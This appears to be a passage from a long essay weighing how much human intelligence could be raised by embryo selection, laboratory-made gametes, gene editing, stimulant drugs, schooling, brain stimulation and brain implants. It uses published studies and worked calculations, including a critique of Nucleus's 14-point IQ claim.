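When Gusev wrote his essay, the best score built directly from IQ tests accounted for about 2.8% of the differences in IQ between people, and one built from data on the schooling of three million people accounted for about 6%. He expected accuracy to stay near that level for some time. Herasight has since reported 16.4%, and if that figure is right, his forecast was too pessimistic.

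His estimate of the ceiling has held up better. He cites research finding that common variants account for about 14% of the differences in IQ through their direct effects on the person who carries them, not through the family. A score that captured all of this would have a within-family effect of √0.14, or 0.37, on test scores as measured. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then add about 6 points. Herasight's uncorrected effect of 0.355 is already close to the 0.37 limit. So although Gusev calls these products snake oil, he and Herasight, which sells one, are fairly close on what a perfect score of this type could do.

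Rare variants might raise the limit. Recent work with whole genomes suggests that common and rare variants together could account for 33% to 40% of the differences in cognitive ability. Choosing among ten embryos with a score that captured all of that would add 9 or 10 points. In the most optimistic case, a company could predict every genetic influence on ability perfectly. Herasight's researchers estimated from the ABCD twins that genes account for 64% of the differences in ability at age nine or ten. The square root of 0.64 gives an effect of 0.8, so choosing among ten embryos would add about 13 points.

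The gain is limited because selection can only choose among the embryos two parents happened to produce. To go much further, people would have to repeat the selection over several generations or edit the genome.

Still, clinics can deliver these gains without a theory of how the brain works. This makes parity per step more believable than it would be if every method of enhancement required such a theory.

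### The claim of 14 points

In September 2026 Nucleus presented a new model and published a figure of 14.3 IQ points for ten embryos, about double what the formula gives. By November the press had reported the figure. InfoVaticana told Spanish readers in the headline of *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026) that the company's AI chooses the child with 14 more IQ points.

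Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* explains that 14.3 points is the expected difference between the highest-scoring embryo and the lowest. Reading this as the gain from selection is a mistake, because parents who didn't use the service would get an embryo that was average on this measure, not the lowest. By Nucleus's own method, the best of ten embryos scores about 7.2 points above average.

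The numbers can be checked. On a bell curve the lowest of ten draws falls as far below the mean, on average, as the highest falls above it, so the expected distance between them is 2 × 1.539, or 3.08 standard deviations. Radar Digital reports that Nucleus's model accounts for about 19% of the differences in cognitive ability in an evaluation among family members. Treating the square root of 0.19, which is 0.436, as the within-family effect gives

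3.08 × 0.707 × 0.436 × 15 = 14.2 points.

Nucleus also gives 10.8 points for five embryos, which matches the result of the same calculation. Its figures are therefore consistent with one another and with Herasight's corrected estimate, which implies a difference of 14.6 points between the best and worst embryos.

The agreement is only slight reassurance about Herasight's unpublished method. Nucleus sells the same kind of product, and it also evaluated its model on siblings from UK Biobank, about 40,000 people of European ancestry. Both companies' predictions could be wrong for people outside UK Biobank.

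On 11 September 2026, the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulator, found that Nucleus had overstated its accuracy on disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour in some of its advertising, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). It concluded that the evidence did not show that Nucleus could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal.

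The ruling is compatible with an average gain of 7 points, because a score can raise the average without reliably predicting how any one child will turn out. Siblings' IQs typically correlate at about 0.45, so they vary around their family's average with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The part of this variation that a score like Herasight's can predict has a standard deviation of less than 5 points, so most of the variation remains unpredictable. A child from the top-ranked of ten embryos would have roughly a one in four chance of ending up below the family's average, and usually at least one of the other nine would have turned out cleverer.

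The large study of schooling made a similar point about predictions for individuals. In a passage Gusev quotes, it said that people should regard such results "essentially as entertainment". This is good advice for an adult who sends off a saliva sample out of curiosity, but less apt for parents who have to choose one embryo anyway and would otherwise choose blindly.

### Fewer embryos and failed transfers

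The calculations so far assume that the best embryo becomes a child, but many transfers fail. Suppose each embryo has an even chance of leading to a birth, whatever its score, and the parents work down the ranking until one succeeds. Half the time they get the best embryo, a quarter of the time the second best, and so on. The expected gain from ten embryos then falls from 7.3 points to 5.3, slightly less than they would get from five embryos that were certain to work. With five embryos, it falls from 5.5 to 3.1, and about 3% of couples use up all five without having a child.

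Ten embryos is also a generous assumption. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* gives ten as the upper end of what a couple may get, and the number of usable embryos drops sharply as women get older. A couple with two embryos could expect to gain at most 2.7 points, before allowing for failure.

Parents usually care about other things too. If they give equal weight to intelligence and an unrelated trait, such as the risk of a disease, the expected gain in each is about 70% of what it would be if they selected for that trait alone. For ten embryos that all work, this means about 5.2 points of IQ. Better health makes up for some of the lost IQ. In *Embryo selection*, the independent researcher Gwern worked through an example with seven traits, including height, diabetes and schizophrenia, and found that selecting on all of them was worth more than selecting on IQ alone.

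### Parents from other backgrounds

Most of the people whose DNA was used to build these scores have European ancestry. A variant that is usually inherited with an influential one in Europeans may not be in other populations, so its weight in the score may be misleading there. Herasight's researchers tested the score on American children in the ABCD study. Its effect was 89% as large in Hispanic children as in children of European ancestry, 66% as large in African American children and 59% as large in East Asian children, though there were only 136 in the last group. If the effect within families shrinks in the same proportion, selecting the best of ten embryos would add about 6.5, 4.8 and 4.3 points respectively, instead of 7.3.

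Gusev cites a steeper fall for an earlier score, which accounted for 2.6% of the differences in IQ among British participants in UK Biobank but only 0.5% or 0.6% among those from Poland, China and Nigeria. The gain from selection depends on the square root of these percentages, so it would fall by a little more than half.

The Polish result is odd, since Poles are genetically much closer to the British than Nigerians are. Herasight, replying to readers of its newsletter, said the most likely explanation was measurement problems due to language skills, and that its disease scores work about as well for Poles as for the British. The language explanation is plausible, because the test consists of verbal and numerical questions in English. It would also mean that part of the fall in the other two groups is due to the test rather than to genetic differences.

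### Effects on other traits

Variants that raise test scores might also have unwanted effects. One reader of Herasight's newsletter worried about accidentally choosing a more autistic child. The company's researchers had checked for such effects on 20 psychological traits in the ABCD children. Those with higher scores for intelligence had slightly fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder, fewer psychotic-like experiences and, if anything, slightly fewer autistic traits.

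These comparisons were between families, so some of the apparent benefits may come from better-off homes. Geneticists have also linked variants for high intelligence to anorexia, but the children were only nine or ten, and anorexia usually begins in adolescence.

For physical diseases, the researchers did compare siblings. In 14 of the 19 conditions they examined, the effect within families was in the same direction as in the population, usually towards less disease. Only the result for high blood pressure was statistically firm. They found no link with Alzheimer's disease, but they had just 461 cases and most of the siblings were still too young for it. So there is no sign of a large hidden harm, although a small one could easily have gone undetected.

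The same sibling comparisons suggest how much the extra ability would change a person's life. Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the polygenic score by about 1.1 standard deviations. In UK Biobank, siblings who scored higher by that much had, on average, about 0.17 standard deviations more education and 0.11 standard deviations more family income than their siblings, but were not measurably happier.

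All of this evidence comes from siblings who were not selected as embryos. No one has tested the intelligence of adults whose parents chose them as embryos for high predicted IQ, because Nucleus launched its embryo service only in June 2025. Most of the data also come from people who went to school in Britain in the middle of the twentieth century, and the same variants may matter more or less for a child starting school in the 2030s. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, Gusev argues that predicting traits is considerably more complicated in embryos than in adults.

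### Price and demand

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening of embryos was not ready for clinics to offer, because there was too little evidence that it was effective and safe. The society also considers selecting for traits such as intelligence and height outside the scope of reproductive medicine, according to Radar Digital. InfoVaticana reported that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics has warned that the field is moving ahead without proof.

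The objection about evidence is strongest for safety. The society could ask for a trial of effectiveness that followed children to adulthood, but parents deciding now can't wait for one, and comparisons between siblings are a reasonable substitute. The objection about scope is a moral judgement, which better data would not settle. Some critics worry more about the effect on families. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, accuses companies like Herasight of pressing parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

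Prices vary widely. Nucleus launched its embryo service at $5,999, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, which dismisses the company's promise of "genetic optimization" as marketing. Newsletters from the Center for Genetics and Society (2025), which is critical of the industry, mention a $30,000 Nucleus package and parents in Silicon Valley willing to pay upwards of $50,000. At $5,999 and an expected gain of 5.3 IQ points, each point costs about $1,100, not including IVF.

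Whether that is worth the money depends on the value of an IQ point. In 2016, when polygenic scores were weaker, Gwern estimated that selection for intelligence would lose American parents an average of $358 if a point had the lowest value in the economic literature, and gain them $6,230 if it had the highest. He identified the quality of the scores as the main constraint. By that reasoning, better scores should have since made selection clearly worthwhile for many couples who are having IVF anyway.

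*Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease, even though people asked in the abstract favour screening for disease. In Britain, couples have used an apparent legal loophole to rank their embryos by predicted IQ, according to a press report that the Center for Genetics and Society summarised.

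However, people's willingness to select embryos is a poor guide to how many will do it, because selection requires IVF. Fewer than one American baby in thirty is conceived that way. If all those babies came from batches of ten embryos ranked for intelligence, with half of the transfers failing, the average IQ of all children born that year would rise by less than 0.2 points. The average gain across a generation could approach the gain for a single selected child only if couples who could conceive naturally chose IVF, with its hormone injections, operation to collect eggs and bill for thousands of dollars.

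## Repeated selection, laboratory-made eggs and gene editing

A typical round of IVF yields about five embryos, and *Superbabies putting the pieces together* explains that probably none of them has a one-in-a-million score. The three main proposals for going further than a single selection allows are to repeat the selection over several generations in a laboratory, to assemble an embryo from chosen chromosomes, or to edit an embryo's DNA at many sites. All three work on the germline, meaning eggs, sperm and embryos, where a genetic change affects the whole person and can pass to that person's children.

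### Repeating the selection

Iterated embryo selection is selective breeding with embryos, rather than adults, as the parents. Technicians rank a batch of embryos by polygenic score and keep the highest-scoring one. They take stem cells from it, which can become any tissue, and turn them into eggs or sperm. They then fertilise the eggs of one chosen embryo with the sperm of another to produce a new batch to rank. They transfer only an embryo from the last round to a womb to grow into a child.

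Repetition works because the two copies of each chromosome swap segments when an egg or sperm forms, and the egg or sperm receives one mixed copy. Embryos in the second round can therefore combine the best segments of two embryos that were already above average. This is much more efficient than choosing from one bigger batch. With the within-family effect of 0.448 that Herasight's researchers estimated, choosing the best of 1,000 embryos would add about 15 IQ points. Two rounds of ten would add almost as much with only 30 embryos, ten from each of two couples and ten from crossing the best embryo of each couple.

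The researcher Carl Shulman described the procedure in 2009, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Iterated embryo selection*. *In vitro eugenics* (Sparrow, 2013) discussed much the same idea, partly as a way to study inherited disease. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimated how much it could achieve, assuming that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Herasight's estimate implies a standard deviation of about 4.75 points (0.707 × 0.448 × 15), so the gains would be smaller.

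| Selection | IQ gain, Shulman and Bostrom | IQ gain with Herasight's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 | 7.3 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 | 11.9 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 | 15.4 |
| Best of 10, five rounds | under 65 | under 37 |
| Best of 10, ten rounds | under 130 | under 73 |

The figures for repeated rounds are upper limits, because each round uses up some of the genetic differences that selection needs. The figures in the last column are just 7.3 times the number of rounds.

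Technicians would also need many donors. Embryos from one couple are siblings, and crossing siblings brings together harmful variants that do damage only when a person inherits two copies. If every cross joined unrelated embryos, an embryo in the tenth round would descend from 2¹⁰, or 1,024, donors and get very little of its DNA from any one of them. Gwern guessed that the first such embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million. At that price nobody could repeat the process for each couple, so parents might have to raise a child unrelated to them. Crossing the final embryos with the parents' own cells would make the child related to them but undo much of the gain.

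### Eggs and sperm from other cells

Clinics already rank human embryos, and laboratories have derived stem cells from them since 1998. But they can't yet make human eggs or sperm from other cells, a process called in vitro gametogenesis.

In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi and his colleagues made mouse eggs from stem cells, and the eggs gave rise to healthy pups that had healthy pups of their own. *Artificial Gametogenesis and In Vitro Spermatogenesis*, a 2025 review, also describes fertile mice produced with laboratory-made sperm. But the 2016 method relied on supporting cells from the ovaries of mouse embryos, and a human version that needed fetal tissue would be impractical.

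Conception, a company that works with Hayashi, has now done part of this with human cells. *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (June 2026) describes how the company's scientists turned blood cells into stem cells and grew these into "mini-ovaries" containing early eggs. The eggs had begun meiosis, the division that leaves an egg with one copy of each chromosome instead of two, but they were too immature to be fertilised. Smela and colleagues (2025), in *Initiation of meiosis from human iPSCs under defined conditions*, started meiosis in human stem cells without any ovarian tissue. More than 15% of the cells entered meiosis, but perhaps only one in a thousand reached an advanced stage.

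*Methods for strong human germline engineering* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, 2025) surveys the whole sequence. Benson-Tilsen says he is an advocate of these methods and not a biologist. In the last stage, doctors can take ovarian tissue from a woman and mature its partly grown eggs in a dish, and children have been born that way. The missing stage is the long period of growth earlier in the sequence, which nobody has reproduced for human eggs made from stem cells.

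Another method starts with a donated egg instead of growing one from scratch. *Creados óvulos humanos fecundables a partir de células de la piel* (Vazquez, 2026) reports preliminary work in which scientists made fertilisable human eggs from skin cells, using the technique that produced Dolly the sheep. They replaced the nucleus of a donated egg with the nucleus of a skin cell. A skin cell has 46 chromosomes and an egg needs 23, so the egg then has to discard exactly one chromosome from each pair. Each new egg uses up a donated one, so the method is little help to anyone who wants hundreds of embryos.

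In May 2026, Paterna Biosciences (2026) announced that it had grown human sperm outside the body and used them to fertilise eggs, which formed embryos. *Have we reached the reproductive frontier of lab-grown sperm?* notes that the company reportedly began with sperm stem cells. An embryo has no such cells, so iterated selection would need sperm grown from a much earlier starting point. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania started from that point, using reprogrammed human and macaque cells. According to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*, the cells became sperm precursors after transplantation into mice and some began meiosis, but none matured. In *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis*, Delange (2026) thinks that companies are commercialising lab-grown sperm too early even for treating infertility.

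Iterated selection therefore depends on a step that works only in mice. Nobody has reported several rounds of the full cycle, with selection in each, in any mammal.

### Choosing whole chromosomes

Besides the two sex chromosomes, a child inherits 44 chromosomes, 22 from each parent. Each parent has two copies of all 22. In natural conception, chance decides what the child gets, whereas chromosome selection would let people choose.

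The potential gain is surprisingly large. The better of two random draws is 0.564 standard deviations above average. If all 44 chromosomes matter equally, the standard deviation of each one's contribution is 1/√44 of the standard deviation of the whole score. Picking the better copy every time would therefore raise the score by

44 × 0.564 / √44 = 3.7 standard deviations,

compared with 1.1 for choosing the best of ten embryos. With Herasight's effect, that is about 25 IQ points in a single generation, from the parents' own DNA. Embryo selection achieves less because good and bad chromosomes mostly cancel out in any one embryo.

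In *Chromosome selection* (2022), an earlier post that he called speculation, Benson-Tilsen suggested that the method might take a few hundred operations and only a few genome sequencings, whereas iterated selection could take thousands of sequencings. One drawback is that two children who both received all the best copies would be almost as alike as identical twins. Parents who wanted ordinary siblings could still keep at least half the gain by giving both children the best copies of half the chromosomes and dividing the rest between them.

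Biologists can move a single chromosome from one cultured cell to another, inefficiently, but nobody has assembled a chosen set of chromosomes in a cell that could become an embryo, in humans or any other animal. Chromosomes are tiny and break easily, and those in sperm are packed so tightly that they are hard to get at. Benson-Tilsen considers transplanting chromosomes intact the hardest part of the method.

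### Editing at many sites

Editing could add useful variants that neither parent carries, but Benson-Tilsen estimates that nearly every variant linked to IQ changes it by less than half a point. A gain of 30 points would take more than 60 successful edits even if each had the largest plausible effect, and realistically hundreds.

Editors also need to know which variant to change, and most variants in a polygenic score only lie close to one that matters. This doesn't affect selection, because nearby variants are usually inherited together, but editing the wrong variant achieves nothing. There are often about five candidates. If editors had to guess among them, 100 edits would change about 20 variants that matter and add less than 10 IQ points. Better data would narrow the choice.

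The most advanced work on human embryos involves far fewer sites. In June 2026 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University published results from base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA. Base editing avoids the chromosome damage that follows when the older CRISPR method cuts both strands (Moran, *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome*). The team altered three genes, one that affects cholesterol and two that control a form of haemoglobin, according to China Science Daily (中国科学报), in *人类胚胎首次实现精准基因编辑，批评者担心引发商业化热潮* (2026). Only some cells in an embryo took up a change, and too much of the RNA that delivers the editor stopped cells from dividing. Egli said that the team had since reduced the unevenness, but that clinical use was still far away.

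Animals have had more edits. The American company eGenesis has bred pigs with 69 changes to their DNA, as a source of organs for transplants. However, 59 of those changes disable copies of the same viral sequence, so one editing tool could target them all. Raising intelligence would require editing hundreds of different places in the DNA.

A laboratory could avoid uneven embryos by editing stem cells in a dish, growing a colony from one correct cell and checking its entire genome. It might then repeat the process to make further edits. But long periods in culture favour mutant cells that multiply quickly, including some with mutations linked to cancer, so technicians would have to keep checking the cells and discarding the mutants. They would also have to turn the finished cell into an egg, a sperm or an embryo that develops normally.

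### Marks on the DNA

Cells carry chemical marks on and around their DNA that help determine which genes they use. A woman's skin cells and eggs have nearly the same DNA sequence but very different marks. Some marks, called imprints, also differ between eggs and sperm, and a fetus needs both sets to grow normally. Benson-Tilsen thinks getting these marks right is the main bottleneck, ahead of improving polygenic scores or producing a cell with the desired genome.

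Dolly the sheep shows what can happen when the marks are not properly reset. Her creators transferred the nuclei of 277 adult sheep cells into eggs. Only 29 developed far enough to go into a womb, and one lamb was born. Laboratory-made eggs and sperm should do better, because making them imitates the natural process that resets the marks. But *Genetic and Epigenetic Risks of Male Infertility in ART*, a 2025 review, reports abnormal marks on imprinted genes in such cells. Another review, *Molecular regulation of primordial germ cell specification* (2026), describes the quality of laboratory-made precursors of eggs and sperm as variable. The mother's imprints are thought to form during the period of egg growth that nobody can yet reproduce.

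The worst outcome is that the marks are good enough for a birth but not for a healthy child. Sequencing the embryo's DNA would not reveal the problem. Iterated selection would take each line of cells through the reset up to ten times, giving errors more chances to occur. Chromosome selection might avoid much of this risk, since a chromosome taken from a natural sperm should already carry the right marks.

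### Adding effects beyond the human range

Even if the cells are perfectly healthy, the projected gains assume that small genetic effects, which researchers estimated in living people, keep adding up. Among the half a million volunteers in UK Biobank, the highest score is probably about 4.7 standard deviations above the mean, which predicts an advantage of about 32 IQ points. Ten rounds of selection could raise the score to almost 11 standard deviations above the mean, far higher than that of anyone who has ever lived.

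Variants that are harmless separately could do harm when so many occur together. Selection could also damage a trait that nobody thought to include in the score. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen discusses an evolutionary version of this worry, known as Algernon's law: if evolution could have produced a brain change that raised intelligence without drawbacks, it should already have done so. The argument is weaker than it looks, because natural selection never removes every slightly harmful mutation, and some old drawbacks no longer matter. For example, a brain that burns more energy is a much smaller burden when food is plentiful.

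Selective breeding is the best evidence that effects keep adding up. Researchers in Illinois began selecting maize for oil content in 1896. After about 100 generations, they had raised it from about 5% to about 20%, far above the level in any plant in the original population. When scientists gave the same feed to a 1957 strain of chicken and a 2005 strain, the 2005 birds weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks.

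Animal breeders raise and measure every generation. They can exclude animals that are lame or infertile, yet fast-growing chickens still have leg and heart problems. In iterated selection, no embryo grows up until the last round, so every choice depends on a prediction. The predictions also become less accurate with each round, because recombination separates the variants in the genetic score from the nearby variants that affect the trait.

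Selective breeding also changes the trait that breeders measure, which may not be the one they want. In the 1920s and 1930s the psychologist Robert Tryon bred rats for their ability to learn a maze. After seven generations, the good and bad learners hardly overlapped in performance. Later tests found that the "bright" rats were not generally better at other kinds of learning. The comparison with human selection is imperfect, because polygenic scores for intelligence draw on more varied tests than one maze, but extreme selection would still magnify whatever besides intelligence raises scores on those tests.

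A gain of 20 or 30 points seems plausible if the cells are healthy, because people with such scores already exist. Estimates of 100 points or more are guesses. Benson-Tilsen's target is seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. He considers going further an unnecessary risk and says pushing IQ too high would cause severe physiological problems.

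### Law and business in 2026

British law permits clinics to implant only embryos made from eggs and sperm that came from a person's ovaries or testes, with no changes to the DNA in the nucleus. This rules out both gene editing and laboratory-made eggs. China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in 2021, after He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies in 2018 and went to prison. In the United States, Congress has used annual budget laws since 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would implant edited embryos. That ban doesn't clearly cover selection without editing, but the agency would probably still require proof that laboratory-made eggs were safe.

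Most companies in the field are trying to treat infertility. Besides Conception and Paterna, Benson-Tilsen lists Ovelle, Ivy Natal, Gameto and Dioseve among those working on eggs. Others are interested in editing. D'Agostino (2026) reports in *Optimized Offspring* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has backed Preventive, a start-up researching embryo editing, and that the chief clinical officer of Nucleus is a co-author of the Columbia study. Nucleus's founder, Kian Sadeghi, called embryo editing a natural addition to the company's services, though not one it could offer soon.

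Egli firmly opposes editing embryos to improve their traits. Stanford law professor Hank Greely worries that rich people will try it anyway, since a suitable laboratory might cost only a few million dollars, and that the children could be sick as a result. Fyodor Urnov of the University of California, Berkeley, considers embryo editing unnecessary even against disease, because clinics can already screen embryos for inherited conditions. If he is right, medical demand will do little to fund the technique's development.

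### Growing up still takes as long

Shulman and Bostrom supposed that stem cells could become mature eggs and sperm within six months. Ten rounds of selection would then take about five years, whereas ten ordinary human generations take about 250 years. Six months may be optimistic, since one team needed about two and a half months just to turn human stem cells into precursors of eggs.

The embryo from the last round would still need nine months in a womb and more than twenty years of childhood and education before it could contribute to research. Benson-Tilsen lists this delay among the method's drawbacks, though he favours funding the work. The delay also limits how fast one improvement can build on another. A laboratory could start a second set of ten rounds as soon as it finished the first, but it would be relying on a score that nobody had tested at such extremes. If it waited to see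 how the first children turned out as adults, each cycle would take at least two decades, however many genetic generations it included.

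## Drugs, training, stimulation and implants for adults

Methods that work on adults do not require waiting for a child to grow up. Researchers have also tested many of them on volunteers, so the evidence is more direct than for laboratory-made eggs.

### Stimulants

Most research on drugs for healthy adults concerns three medicines. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate, often sold as Ritalin, and dextroamphetamine for attention deficit disorder, and modafinil for narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep without warning during the day. All three affect dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that is important for motivation.

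Stimulant drugs have small effects on healthy adults' test performance. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled the results of placebo-controlled trials. Methylphenidate raised scores by an average of 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by 0.12, while dextroamphetamine had no reliable effect. If the 0.21 applied to general cognitive ability, it would equal about 3 IQ points. But the tests measured narrower skills, and the gain presumably disappears when the drug wears off.

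Memory seems to benefit most. According to *The impact of neuroscience on society*, a 2015 review, amphetamine and methylphenidate mainly help people recall material after a delay, which suggests that the drugs help the brain store what it has learned. The evidence on attention is less consistent. Roberts and colleagues found that methylphenidate improved attention, but an earlier meta-analysis, cited in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, found no significant improvement in attention or in executive function, the ability to plan and control one's behaviour.

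Simple laboratory tests may also be a poor guide to difficult work. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, therefore used the knapsack problem, in which people choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. An obvious method is to pack the items with the most value per kilogram first, but it can fail badly. Suppose the bag holds 10 kg, and the choice is between one 6 kg item worth $66 and two 5 kg items worth $50 each. The 6 kg item has the most value per kilogram, but packing it leaves no room for either of the 5 kg items, which are worth $100 together.

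Forty adults aged 18 to 35 came to four sessions at least a week apart. At each session they took a different treatment, either one of the three drugs or a placebo, without knowing which, and then tried eight knapsack problems twice each. They found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. The average value of what they packed fell slightly on the drugs.

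The drugs did make people try harder. They spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem on methylphenidate and about 19 seconds longer on dextroamphetamine. They also moved items in and out of the bag six or seven more times. The increases on modafinil were too small to be statistically reliable. But each move added less value on all three drugs, apparently because people chose items more randomly.

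Participants who gained more than average per move when taking the placebo tended to fall below average when taking the drugs, while weaker participants improved. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to improve the best researchers. But the trial tested only 40 people, with single doses and one kind of puzzle, so the reversal needs replication.

Stimulants may still be useful. *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”*, a 2025 review, describes research in which methylphenidate made students more interested in monotonous tasks such as mathematical exercises. A drug that gets someone through two more hours of dull work can be valuable even if it doesn't help them solve problems they couldn't solve before.

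### Training and schooling

*Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (Jaeggi et al., 2008) reported that a mental exercise had raised people's scores on reasoning tests. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds while using it. The trainees watched a square move around a screen while listening to a series of letters, and had to notice when the position or the letter matched the one a set number of steps earlier. If the result had held up, almost anyone could have used a cheap computer program to get better at reasoning.

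Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications in *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence or Other Measures of "Far Transfer"*. Working memory training made people better at similar memory tasks, but it produced no convincing gain in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic when the comparison group also did some activity. Giving the comparison group an activity matters because people who know they have had special training may expect to improve and try harder on the final test.

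Schooling works better. Clever children tend to stay at school longer, so a simple comparison of graduates and dropouts would exaggerate its effect. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined data on more than 600,000 people from studies that dealt with this problem in different ways:

- Studies that took account of people's scores before the extra schooling found a gain of about 1.2 IQ points per year.
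- Studies of laws that made children stay at school longer found about 2.1 points per year.
- Studies of children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are nearly the same age but a year apart in schooling, found about 5.2 points per year.

The overall average gain was 3.4 IQ points per year of schooling. Nobody has established that the gains from successive years add up, but if they do, two more years would raise IQ by nearly as much as choosing the best of ten embryos. Schooling may also improve the particular skills that tests require more than it improves *g*. Most of the evidence comes from children and teenagers, and a 35-year-old engineer with a doctorate has already had most of whatever gain schooling can provide.

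### Stimulation and the evolutionary test

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp, which makes the brain tissue underneath more excitable. People can buy a device or build one at home. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015) pooled studies of single sessions in healthy people and found no reliable effect on thinking. Grover and colleagues (2023) reported modest improvements across about 100 studies of a related method that uses alternating current. Neither method has produced a general rise in intelligence.

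Improving one ability may also impair another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh in which people learned a new set of number symbols during brain stimulation. Stimulating one area of the brain helped them learn but made their use of the new knowledge less automatic. Stimulating a different area had the opposite effects.

Algernon's law would predict trade-offs like this. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Bostrom and the researcher Anders Sandberg turned the same idea into a test for any enhancement by asking why, if the change is so good, people haven't already evolved to be that way. Extra dopamine, for example, looks doubtful as a general improvement because the brain can already adjust its own supply.

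Bostrom and Sandberg accepted three kinds of answer. The first is that conditions have changed. Losing interest in a repetitive task may have been useful to a hunter who had found nothing all morning, but it hinders an accountant. The second is that natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, which are not always the traits people want. Someone might accept a change that improved their mathematics even if it made them less interested in having children. The third is that evolution had no way of producing the change. It works through small genetic steps, and no series of mutations could have given people knowledge of algebra or a metal wire in the brain.

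Schooling and implants both pass the test for that last reason. Passing only removes one reason for doubt, and doesn't show that an enhancement works.

### What an implant records

Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses. A brain–computer interface detects electrical activity in the brain and uses software to turn it into words, cursor movements or other commands. Electrodes inside the brain give the clearest signal because they can pick up pulses from individual neurons.

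*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a paralysed man who could barely speak intelligibly. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerves that control movement. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls his speech muscles. When he tries to speak, software estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he intends, and a language model works out the most likely words.

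Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words per minute and rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct. Other implants decode attempted hand movements. A person paralysed by a spinal cord injury typed 22 words per minute with one of these, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

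These results are life-changing for someone who has lost the ability to speak. But *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reports that the fastest speech implant it reviewed reached 78 words per minute, about half the 160 of natural conversation, so a healthy person would gain nothing by switching to one.

### Ten bits per second

Elon Musk, a founder of the implant company Neuralink, argues that people communicate with computers too slowly because they have to use their fingers, and that a faster connection would let them live in "symbiosis" with AI. In 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that implants might reach a million bits per second within five years.

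A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, used this unit to measure how fast people think and act. An expert typist types 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is

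2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Slow fingers don't seem to explain why people process information so slowly. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solve it from memory with their eyes covered. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. One record holder memorised the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, with hardly any need to move. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds reached about 18 bits per second. By comparison, the light-sensitive cells for colour vision in one eye can transmit more than a billion bits per second.

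The same method gives rates for the implants, counting five characters per word and one bit per character.

| Way of producing language | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing implant | 22 | 1.8 |
| Speech implant in daily use at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Fastest speech implant in the review | 78 | 6.5 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Natural conversation | 160 | 13 |

Companies often quote rates for moving a cursor to a target, which they calculate differently. Choosing one of 32 equally likely squares conveys 5 bits, so two correct choices per second convey 10 bits per second. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that several Neuralink users have exceeded 10 bits per second, while able-bodied people typically manage 8 to 10 with a mouse. The man in Card and colleagues' study reached 2.9 bits per second with his cursor.

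Paradromics (2026), another implant company, reported much higher average rates of 202 and 230 bits per second in two sheep. Its researchers played rapid sequences of tones and used recordings from the part of the brain that processes sound to predict which tones the sheep had heard. These rates measure how much information about sound the implant can pick up, so they don't show that a sheep or a person could deliberately communicate that fast.

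Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through any implant at about 10 bits per second, so he could just as well use a telephone. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" this limit.

### Objections to the estimate

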